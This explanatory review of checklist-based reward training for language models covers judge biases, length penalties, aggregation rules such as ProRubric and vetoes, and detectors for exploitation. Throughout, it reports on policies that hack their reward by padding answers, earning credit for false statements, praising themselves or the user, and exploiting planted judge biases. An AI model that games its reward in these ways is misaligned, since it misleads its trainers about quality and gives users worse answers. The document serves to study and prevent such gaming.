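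Researchers disagree about how much of the problem comes from missing penalties and how much from aggregation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* emphasises aggregation, because grouping the same criteria recovered a third of the quality its policy had lost. FORK both adds a measure and changes the aggregation, so its success alone doesn't show which matters more. But Ryu and colleagues also tried a plain average of precision and the checklist score, which lets a high score on one offset a low score on the other. Precision reached 55.3, even higher than with the harmonic mean, while the checklist score fell to 26.2. Measuring precision was evidently enough to reduce the padding, and the harmonic mean mainly protected the checklist score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also acknowledges that grouping acts only on what the criteria name, so any other fault still goes unpenalised.

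### Biases of judges without a checklist

Most of this evidence relies on judges that compare answers without a checklist, and these have biases of their own, the best known being a preference for length. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 news articles and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons, although the winner and loser differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. When all summaries had the same length budget, the slightly longer one won 57% of the time.

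Human raters sometimes prefer longer answers too, so a judge's preference for them is not always a mistake. But *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that when human raters called a tie and the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer response 68.7% of the time.

A bias towards length would favour the trained model's long answers, so it can't explain why judges preferred the untrained model. Some judges prefer shorter answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded responses without adding facts, and Claude slightly preferred the originals. Yet in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the untrained model on 68% of prompts, less often than the other two judges did.

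The order of the answers can also change a judge's verdict. Zarei and colleagues found that swapping two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and averaged the scores, which should cancel most of this effect.

The judges' instructions are a more serious concern. Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges to rate conciseness and relevance separately before giving an overall score, and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. In effect, the judges without the checklist had a short list of general criteria that penalised the faults the training checklists mostly left out.

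Different instructions for comparing answers can change which model wins. Another of Ryu and colleagues' models, trained with precision criteria written separately for each prompt, gave answers that averaged 6,748 characters. It won 20.7% of comparisons under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions and 88.6% under another team's. Ryu and colleagues did not report the standard checklist model's results under the second set, so its very low win rate might also depend on the instructions. Medical answers also got much worse after checklist training when judged by a separate standard, the physicians' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

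### Subtracting points for length

If longer answers collect more points, an evaluation can subtract the points that length alone tends to earn. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) does this for HealthBench. OpenAI explains that long answers have more chances to meet positive criteria and can raise the score without being more useful. It ran several of its models at different verbosity settings, measured how the score changed with length, and fitted a straight line:

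$$\text{adjusted score}=\text{score}-2.99\times\frac{\text{length}-2000}{500}$$

The score runs from 0 to 100, and length is the average number of characters in a response. The score stays the same at an average of 2,000 characters, falls by 2.99 points for each additional 500, and rises at the same rate for shorter responses. The penalty for each additional 500 characters is 3.92 points on a harder set of HealthBench questions and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians. It is 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that physicians agreed on, but models already score about 95 there and have little room to improve.

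The adjustment can erase one model's lead over another. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 50.8 on HealthBench with answers of 2,208 characters, and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 47.9 with answers of 1,724. After the adjustment, both score 49.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same penalties and notes that the models' prompts don't include their details. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged only 1,760 characters, so the adjustment raised its HealthBench score from 56.9 to 58.3.

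Mahmoud and colleagues' training raised their model's HealthBench score from 21.2 to 30.8, while its answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. Adjusted for length with OpenAI's formula, the scores are 20.8 and 22.2, so the gain shrinks from 9.6 points to 1.4. This is only a rough illustration of how much length contributed, because OpenAI fitted the penalty to its own models and used an updated version of the benchmark.

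A length penalty takes little compute and needs no judge, but it penalises a warning about a drug interaction as much as padding of the same length, and a false statement no more than a true one. It therefore discourages a policy from adding unnecessary claims but gives it no incentive to make the remaining ones accurate. The tighter length limit in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* barely helped.

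## When the judge credits criteria that were not met

A checklist can include every important criterion and still reward a bad answer if the judge misapplies it. In the ibuprofen example, the answer that wrongly calls the combination harmless earns 0.50, and the best correct answer earns 0.90. If the judge mistakenly credits the wrong answer with the warning about blood-pressure medicine, its reward rises to 1.00. It then has the highest advantage of the four sampled answers (+1.1, against +0.8 for the best correct answer), so training most strongly reinforces the answer with the false statement.

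### How often judges give undeserved credit

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues had several candidate judges grade the model's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. To measure the judges' mistakes, they compared the verdicts with the majority vote of their panel of three stronger models. The table shows mistakes as a share of all criteria.

| Judge | Medicine, wrongly credited | Medicine, wrongly denied | Science, wrongly credited | Science, wrongly denied |
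|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

On a list of twenty criteria, GPT-4o-mini would wrongly credit about two in medicine and four in science, while GPT-OSS-120B would wrongly credit about one in either subject. Every judge wrongly gave credit more often than it wrongly withheld it, partly because most criteria were unmet, so there were more chances to make that mistake.

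For the same reason, these shares understate the problem. By the panel's count, the untrained model's medical answers met only 25% to 30% of the checklist by weight. So roughly a third of the credit GPT-4o-mini gave them was undeserved, as was roughly a sixth of the credit GPT-OSS-120B gave them.

Judges do much worse on disputed criteria. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,486 criteria for judges to grade and classed a case as hard if four other models still disagreed about it after a second look. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell from 84.4% on the easy cases to 56.0% on the hard ones, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 89.6% to 75.9%. Language models also supplied the reference answers, and human checkers agreed with 85% of a sample, so some of the apparent mistakes may be correct verdicts.

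The error rate alone does not determine how much harm a judge does in training. Suppose a judge credits an unmet criterion with probability $a$ and denies credit for a met one with probability $b$, purely at random. Meeting the criterion then raises the expected credit by

$$(1-b)-a=1-a-b$$

For GPT-4o-mini in medicine, this comes to about 0.6, so random mistakes at this rate would weaken the training signal without reversing it. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous because they can stall or ruin training even if they are rare at first. For example, if a judge tends to accept confident-sounding answers, the policy can learn to sound confident.

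In experiments with judges of maths answers, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026) could predict which flaw a policy would exploit first by multiplying how often the policy produced each flaw by how often the judge accepted it.

### Undeserved credit during training

Mahmoud and colleagues trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B, in medicine and again in science, and kept the other settings the same. Every 25 steps, they had the current policy answer 300 test prompts and identified the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They call the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects the exploitation rate:

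$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the new credit was eventually undeserved in both subjects. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem in medicine, where the undeserved share of new credit also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

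The rate is a share of new credit, so it rises when genuine improvements run out, even if the policy has not got better at triggering mistakes. The panel's score for the weak judge's medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The training judge's score kept climbing, so after the first half of training its extra reward no longer reflected improvement in the panel's score.

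The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, its members matched the experts about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did, with scores of 79 to 81 on a standard measure of agreement. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Some of the strong judge's credit that is counted as undeserved may therefore be correct, although this is less likely because all three panel models must reject it.

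HealthBench provides a check with different criteria and a different grader, GPT-4.1. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9 at step 350 and was still 31.6 at step 450. Training with the weak judge therefore still produced a net improvement on this benchmark.

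### Three kinds of mistake

The researchers collected 53,447 cases from the four runs to find out why the training judges gave undeserved credit. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and both sides' explanations and described the mistake in one sentence. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions. The shares below are the researchers' figures, and the examples are invented.

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | Response that wrongly gets credit |
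|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Warns about the interaction and advises telling a doctor before taking ibuprofen | Warns about the interaction but never mentions a doctor |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | Advises telling a doctor before taking ibuprofen | "Some painkillers are unsuitable for people with high blood pressure" |
| Accepting a related topic or concept as the claim | 29.4% | Warns that ibuprofen can interfere with blood-pressure medicine | "Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach" |

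The most common error was crediting a criterion when only some of its parts were met, even though the grading instructions required all of them. Crediting an answer just for being on topic is particularly dangerous for factual criteria. For example, a judge that checks only the topic could credit an answer with warning against combining ibuprofen and blood-pressure medicine when the answer actually calls the combination harmless.

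GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the mistakes come from the difficulty of checking criteria rather than from weaknesses specific to one model. However, they required GPT-5.4 to begin every description with "The verifier failed because it", so the analysis could not identify cases where the training judge was right and the panel was wrong.

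Judges can also be too strict. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.7 denied credit because an answer did not explicitly call a measure necessary, although the criterion did not require that.

### Criteria that are easier to grade

The obvious remedy for compound criteria is to split them, but credit for the easy part can then make up for failing the hard part. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) calls a criterion atomic if it contains exactly one requirement that can fail independently. The compound example in the table would become two criteria, one for the warning and one for the advice to tell a doctor.

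For the other two kinds, a criterion should state the exact claim the response must make. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" over "Mentions the capital city of Canada". The judge then doesn't have to decide how closely a response must address the topic to earn credit.

A judge that is shown the expected answer may see it in a response that never gives it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* avoids this for criteria that a script can check. A language model extracts the relevant value from the response without seeing the expected one, and a script compares the two. This works for a date or a number but not for an explanation of why two medicines interact.

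*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) also describes a way to test a criterion on the judge before training. The criterion's author grades a response by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge objected to the words "his heart". The author fixed the criterion by specifying repeated consonant sounds at the start of stressed syllables. Testing every criterion this way takes human work, which is impractical for a collection as large as Li and colleagues' 110,000 checklists.

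A long checklist might also be harder to grade than a short one. Pan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when they graded one criterion at a time instead of the whole list at once, and when they explained their reasoning before grading. But in a medical test by Mahmoud and colleagues, grading criteria separately changed agreement with human experts by less than 1.5 points, so the advantage may depend on the judge and the task.

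### Choosing a better judge

A good checklist cannot always make up for a weak judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies with judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first. The policies' reward kept rising while their scores from a stronger reference judge began to fall. Giving the weak judges criteria written by the reference judge still did not produce strong policies.

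Policies trained with judges that reasoned before giving a verdict received very high scores from the reference judge. Gupta and Joshi interpret this less favourably, because the reference judge also overrated the policies' outputs. A high score from a stronger judge is therefore not proof of quality, particularly if the policy has learned a style that both judges score highly.

Measuring judges' accuracy before training gives only a rough guide to which one to choose. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) compared judges on medical, legal and financial checklists. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of a judge's credits that are deserved with the share of deserved credits that it gives. Three frontier models served as the reference. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the reference better than Grok 4.20 did, but the medical policy trained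 with it scored 0.37, while the one trained with Grok scored 0.46. Training with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B produced a policy that scored 0.45.

Two judges with nearly the same agreement scores can have opposite effects on training. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B both had an F1 of about 0.76. Training with Gemma as the judge improved the policy, while a Qwen3-8B policy trained with Qwen3-8B as its judge ended below its starting score. These results show that a cheap judge is not necessarily a bad one, but Plesner and colleagues can't say why the two judges had different effects, because they did not run a dedicated test of whether policies exploited particular biases.

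Using two judges can help if their disagreements reveal mistakes. In *Judging the Judges*, training with the average of two judges' marks gave a HealthBench score of 30.7, compared with 29.6 and 33.8 when training with each judge alone. Excluding the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most raised the score to 34.7. The judges gave one overall mark after reading the checklist, so the experiment did not test verdicts on single criteria. Excluding disagreements can't catch mistakes that both judges make, and the similar errors of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B suggest that shared mistakes could be common.

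### A signal for when to stop training

If a policy trained with a weak judge peaks early, the developer could stop training there. However, the training judge's score keeps rising past the peak, so it can't show when to stop, and consulting three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalisation gap.

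The idea is to compare how the policy writes with and without access to the checklist. At each checkpoint, the researchers put the checklist in the policy's instructions and sampled ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the same policy considers those responses with the checklist and without it:

$$\Delta=\text{mean}\left[\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,C)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $C$ the checklist, $y$ a response written with access to the checklist, and $\ell$ the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy's responses become more like those it would write if given the checklist.

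This comparison works only if responses written with the checklist are good and stay good. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored these responses 0.75 before training and between 0.79 and 0.83 afterwards. Without the checklist, the policy never scored above 0.38. The untrained model could thus meet most of the criteria when given the checklist, though this was easier because many criteria contain the facts they ask for.

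The gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 in the four main runs. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training. The gap's best point was always within 100 steps of the panel score's best point. Longer responses do not explain the pattern, since responses lengthened most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

The practical benefit was modest. Across medical policies of three sizes trained with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping when the training judge's score was highest. The gap also can't detect faults that the checklist omits. With the strong judge, it kept closing until the end of training, even though judges without the checklist preferred the untrained model's answers.

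### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, several biases act at once and nobody knows exactly when a policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL to study one bias at a time. One judge grades the response against its criteria, and a second judge adds a bonus if the response contains a chosen feature:

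$$\text{training reward}=\text{checklist score}+0.5\times\text{bonus}$$

The bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The researchers record the bonus and the checklist score separately, so they can see when the policy starts to gain the bonus while losing checklist score. They tested four features: particular words, a friendly closing tone, praise for the response itself, and a rigid format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, for eight runs in total.

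The policy exploited six of the eight planted biases. The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the first step when the bonus had noticeably raised the average reward and the feature was common among high-scoring responses. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

| Task | Planted preference | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly closing | 68 | 1.02 |
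| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Friendly closing | Not exploited | – |
| HealthBench | Rigid format | Not exploited | – |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. A value below 1 means the feature was less common in good responses. Wang and colleagues argue that a policy finds a bias sooner if the feature often accompanies good responses, because training then reinforces both together. The self-praise runs fit this well. The other four ratios are close to 1 and do not predict the order exactly, so the six runs provide only limited support for the argument.

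The policy also began exploiting the word preference earlier when the bonus was larger. On HealthBench, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0.

Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly. The rigid format was the exception, apparently because the small policy, Qwen3-4B, could not produce it reliably. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the rigid format in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

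The bias that the model took longest to find, a bonus for self-praise, did the most damage. Without a planted bias, training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bonus, the score fell to 36.1, while the other two exploited biases left it slightly above its starting point. A short training run with no visible problems therefore doesn't show that a judge is safe to use in a longer one.

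Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the onset of exploitation. It has access to the prompts, responses, criteria and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late responses, looks for a feature that has become more common, and narrows down when the change began. Using Qwen3.5-plus, it detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates were off from the reference onset by an average of 20 steps. The general-purpose coding agent Claude Code, using the same model, was off by an average of 33 steps. A simpler monitor that inspected a fixed sample of steps failed to detect exploitation in three of the runs.

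The agent was better at finding when exploitation began than at explaining it. For instance, it attributed the friendly closings to padding with "meta-commentary". It analysed complete logs after training finished, and every run in the test contained exploitation, so the results don't show how often it would raise a false alarm during healthy training.

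## Making criteria count only when they hold together

A developer who catches a policy gaming its reward can stop the run, but the same reward would favour the same behaviour next time. Changing how the criteria are combined addresses one cause, because it can stop easy criteria from making up for a missed hard one. Under a weighted sum, a response that misses any one criterion can still earn points for the others. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, tell the model that writes their checklists that omitting an "essential" point invalidates the response, but their weighted sum deducts only some of the points.

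Researchers have tried several stricter rules, with mixed results. In medical training, a method called ProRubric recovered more than a third of the quality lost by using a weighted sum. In another set of experiments, two strict rules did worse than the weighted sum on every benchmark.

### What an easy point is worth

The rules differ mainly in how much a policy gains from meeting one more easy criterion.

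| Rule | How it works | What an easy criterion is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Adds up the weights of the criteria that hold | Always its share of the total weight |
| All-or-nothing group | Pays a group's weight only if every criterion in it holds | Nothing, unless the rest of the group holds |
| Veto | Sets the whole reward to zero if a critical criterion fails | Its usual share, or nothing if the veto applies |
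| Minimum score | Pays the score of the worst criterion | Nothing, unless it is the worst one |
| One overall grade | The judge reads the whole checklist and gives a single mark | No fixed amount, since the judge decides |

With an overall grade of this kind, the judge still sees the checklist. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way.

The next table applies the rules to the four ibuprofen answers. It leaves out the overall grade, which no formula can predict. The all-or-nothing groups pair the factual criterion with completeness (15 points) and style with formatting (5 points).

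| Answer | Criteria met | Weighted sum | Two groups | Veto by the factual criterion | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completeness, style, formatting | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Factual, completeness, style | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0 |
| C | Style, formatting | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Completeness, formatting | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Answer A, which wrongly calls the combination harmless, earns less under every alternative. In the grouped version, its account of the dose earns no credit without the warning. The minimum score is too strict here. Even the correct answer B gets zero for lacking bullet points, so all four answers get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them.

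The rules also differ when the policy fails to sample answer B. The weighted sum then gives answer A an advantage of +1.3. With two groups, A ties with C at +0.7, so training still reinforces the false statement. With the veto, all three remaining answers get an advantage of zero, so training neither reinforces the false statement nor teaches the policy the right one.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes a more flexible rule that links criteria in a graph, so credit for one can depend on meeting another. For instance, credit for explaining the dose could depend on giving the warning, while credit for using plain words stays separate. However, someone has to work out these links for every checklist.

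### How ProRubric groups criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that medical models trained on a weighted sum of checklist criteria met more criteria but gave worse answers by physicians' standards. It introduces ProRubric, in which a language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups before training. These groups, called dimensions, follow the stages of the task. In medical triage, the stages are ruling out emergencies, planning examinations and deciding where the patient should go. The language model then rewrites each group as a short paragraph and gives it the combined weight of its criteria.

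For the prompt about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, this turned 32 criteria into four dimensions.

| Dimension | Weight | One way to fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | Presenting the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | Offering only harmless explanations |
| Expected examinations | 36 | Not outlining the examinations |
| Clear communication | 20 | Using unexplained jargon |

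Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which lists conditions that void the dimension regardless of what else the response contains. The clause can cover faults that no original criterion mentioned, such as burying the main decision under unrequested material. A policy can offset a negative weight in a sum by adding more content, but added content can't restore a voided dimension.

The rule for combining the dimensions is

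$$R=\frac{W_1S_1+W_2S_2+\dots+W_DS_D}{W_1+W_2+\dots+W_D},\qquad S_d=\prod_{i\text{ in }d}q_i$$

$D$ is the number of dimensions, $W_d$ is the combined weight of the criteria in dimension $d$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the response complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if not. $S_d$ is the product of the $q_i$ for all criteria in dimension $d$. A single zero makes the product zero, so a dimension earns its weight only if the response complies with all its criteria.

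ProRubric limits compensation between criteria but does not eliminate it, because it still combines the dimensions in a weighted sum. A response that misses the emergency after the car accident can earn the other 174 of 233 points, or 75% of the full reward.

If the policy meets each criterion $i$ independently with probability $p_i$, the expected reward rises with $p_i$, for a criterion in dimension $d$, at the rate

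$$\frac{W_d}{W_1+W_2+\dots+W_D}\times\text{product of the other probabilities in dimension }d$$

When a dimension counts only if all its criteria are met, improving one criterion is worth more if the others are likely to be met. Suppose a dimension has three equally weighted criteria, which the policy meets with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Per unit of probability, improving the hard criterion is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the dimension's weight, nine times as much as improving an easy one (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). In a weighted sum, improving any of the three would be worth 0.33.

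But if the policy met each of the three criteria only 10% of the time, improving any one of them would be worth just 0.01. Grouping rewards a policy for finishing a nearly complete dimension but gives it little reward for starting on one with several unmet criteria. In the experiments, policies did complete dimensions more often when only one criterion was unmet at the start. The same happened with an ordinary weighted sum, however, so this pattern is not evidence that the formula describes what grouping changed.

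Strict groups of criteria also make success rarer. In the example with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, all three criteria hold 8.1% of the time, so about half of the groups of eight responses contain no success. In those groups, the dimension gives no training signal. When the researchers merged each checklist into a single dimension, all responses received the same reward in 63% to 66% of the sampled groups.

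The product is an idealised description of the scoring, because the judge reads each paragraph and gives one verdict on the whole dimension. Judges are bad at this kind of verdict. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges most often gave undeserved credit by accepting a response that met only part of a compound criterion, and every ProRubric dimension is a compound criterion.

### How much quality the grouping recovered

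The researchers first repeated their edits to the untrained model's medical answers to see which edits would raise each reward. The table shows the changes in reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric | One overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
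| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

All three alternatives removed most of the credit for naming an item. ProRubric also penalised the needless test, but the overall grade did so almost as strongly without any failure clauses. None of the rules penalised deleting the key advice much. With grouping, this may be because the dimension had already failed and had no credit left to lose.

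The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with each rule, using the same prompts and three runs per rule.

| Reward | Held-out physician criteria | Checklist score | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
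| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

ProRubric and the overall grade each recovered nearly 40% of the loss on the physicians' criteria, while grouping the unchanged criteria recovered about a third. The checklist score also rose, so the improvement did not come from learning less. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the held-out score was 62.5 before training. It fell to 29.5 after training on a weighted sum, but only to 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with an overall grade.

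Under the successful rules, no single criterion earns a fixed number of points on its own. Credit did not have to be strictly all-or-nothing, since ProRubric did about as well when the judge graded each dimension on four levels, and the overall grade involved no groups. For medical questions, a developer could apparently get most of the benefit by asking the judge for one overall grade, without rewriting any checklists.

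DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's dimensions and graded the final answers, which might favour the method. With GPT-5.6-luna as the grader, ProRubric still beat the weighted sum (20.3 against 14.4), but grouping the unchanged criteria scored slightly higher (22.4). This supports changing how criteria are combined more clearly than it supports rewriting them.

Rewriting the criteria mattered more for science questions. On the four general held-out criteria, a weighted sum lowered the science score by 11.2 points. ProRubric recovered 7.5 of those points, while grouping the unchanged criteria or giving one grade recovered at most 3.2. The researchers think that a bundle of unchanged criteria about derivations overloads the judge. In dialogue, ProRubric cut the loss from 7.1 points to 0.3, and in writing it raised the gain from 16.0 to 24.3.

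ProRubric did worse than the weighted sum on ResearchQA, a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, scoring 61.1 against 62.9 with the smaller model. Its answers summarised the main approaches but sometimes left out niche ones. Awarding points for each additional item is appropriate if users want an exhaustive list.

The medical policies also kept some of the old problem. In a repeat of the training, the ProRubric policy was still ahead after 50 steps, with a held-out score of 50.3 compared with 35.9 for the weighted sum, but ProRubric's score fell to 35.3 by step 300. Extra material still helps a response complete more dimensions, and ProRubric's answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Judges without the checklist disagreed about whether the training had helped. In pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model 33% of the time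 and GPT-5.6-luna chose it 80% of the time.

A mild KL penalty, which discourages drift from the starting model, helped further. With a penalty of 0.01, ProRubric scored 48.0 on the physicians' held-out criteria and 30.5 on the checklist. The weighted sum needed a penalty four times as strong to reach a similar held-out score, and it then scored only 28.4 on the checklist.

### A veto on flattery and self-praise

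A veto suits faults that should never earn a reward, whatever else a response does well. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They were training Qwen3-30B-A3B on writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, and built the veto after the policy quickly learned in early runs to exploit particular criteria without genuinely improving.

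The team collected responses with unusually high rewards, looked for recurring patterns, and wrote an anti-hacking criterion for use in later stages of training. It targets two habits:

- Praising the user's question at the start, as in "This is a great question."
- Praising the response itself, for example by calling it well structured and comprehensive.

A response with either habit gets a reward of zero. The judge follows a detailed procedure that includes isolating the opening sentence and checking whether any praise is for the question or only for its subject. For example, "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" does not count as praise for the question.

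Huang, Zhuang and colleagues report that the criterion prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer. The finished model's average score on seven writing, emotional intelligence and instruction-following benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5. But they published no comparison without the veto, so its share of this gain is unknown. They built more than 10,000 checklists and found that indiscriminately adding more brought only marginal gains.

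Other designs use the same idea. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the checklist score $r$ by the verdicts on its anti-hacking criteria:

$$r_{\text{veto}}=r\prod_j s_j$$

Each $s_j$ is 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails, so a single failure cancels the whole reward. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a gentler version for image generation. When its method detects a known exploit, it removes any positive reward from a model of people's preferences but leaves a negative one unchanged. Avoiding the exploit adds no reward, so the veto doesn't give the policy a new way to increase its reward.

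A veto also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of good responses on each of five vetoes, and the errors are independent, 23% of good responses get no reward. Vetoes therefore work best for faults that a judge can recognise reliably. They also work better when the policy often avoids the fault, because the policy learns nothing from a group in which every response loses its reward.

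### Where the weighted sum did better

In *Focal Reward*, Huang and colleagues compared a veto and a minimum score with ordinary weighted sums. They trained three models on checklists for general and science prompts and tested them on six benchmarks. The table shows the averages.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
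| Minimum score | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Weighted sum, weights from GPT-4o | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |

Training with the two strict rules improved the models on average, but both rules led to lower scores than the two weighted sums on every benchmark with every model. On AlpacaEval, training with the veto lowered the largest model's score from 63.4 to 57.5, while training with equal weights raised it to 73.6.

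The choice of benchmarks explains part of the conflict with ProRubric. AlpacaEval compares whole answers, so an answer with one serious flaw can still win if it is otherwise better. On HealthBench, the strict rules trailed equal weights by only 0.1 to 2.8 points. Huang and colleagues did not test their models on the held-out physician criteria, where a strict rule might have helped more.

But ProRubric also beat its own weighted sum on WritingBench (67.1 against 64.6), Arena-Hard (18.6 against 17.3) and HealthBench (34.7 against 31.9). *Focal Reward* used versions of the same three benchmarks, so the rules or the checklists probably matter too.

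The minimum score discards much more information than ProRubric does. Suppose one response scores 9, 9, 8 and 3 on four criteria and another scores 4, 4, 4 and 3. Both have a minimum of 3, so they get the same reward even though the first is much better. A single mistaken score can also determine the whole reward. With four dimensions of different weights, ProRubric can distinguish up to 16 combinations of yes-or-no verdicts.

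*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* measured how much information coarse verdicts can lose. A judge based on Mistral-7B scored groups of responses with known correct verdicts. The average of its continuous scores ranked 75.3% of the groups entirely correctly. When the researchers first rounded every score to yes or no, which creates many ties, the figure fell to 31.4%. They did not train policies in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much the lost detail would harm the final answers. In the ProRubric experiments, using a single dimension lowered the checklist score by 1.5 points but left the held-out score unchanged.

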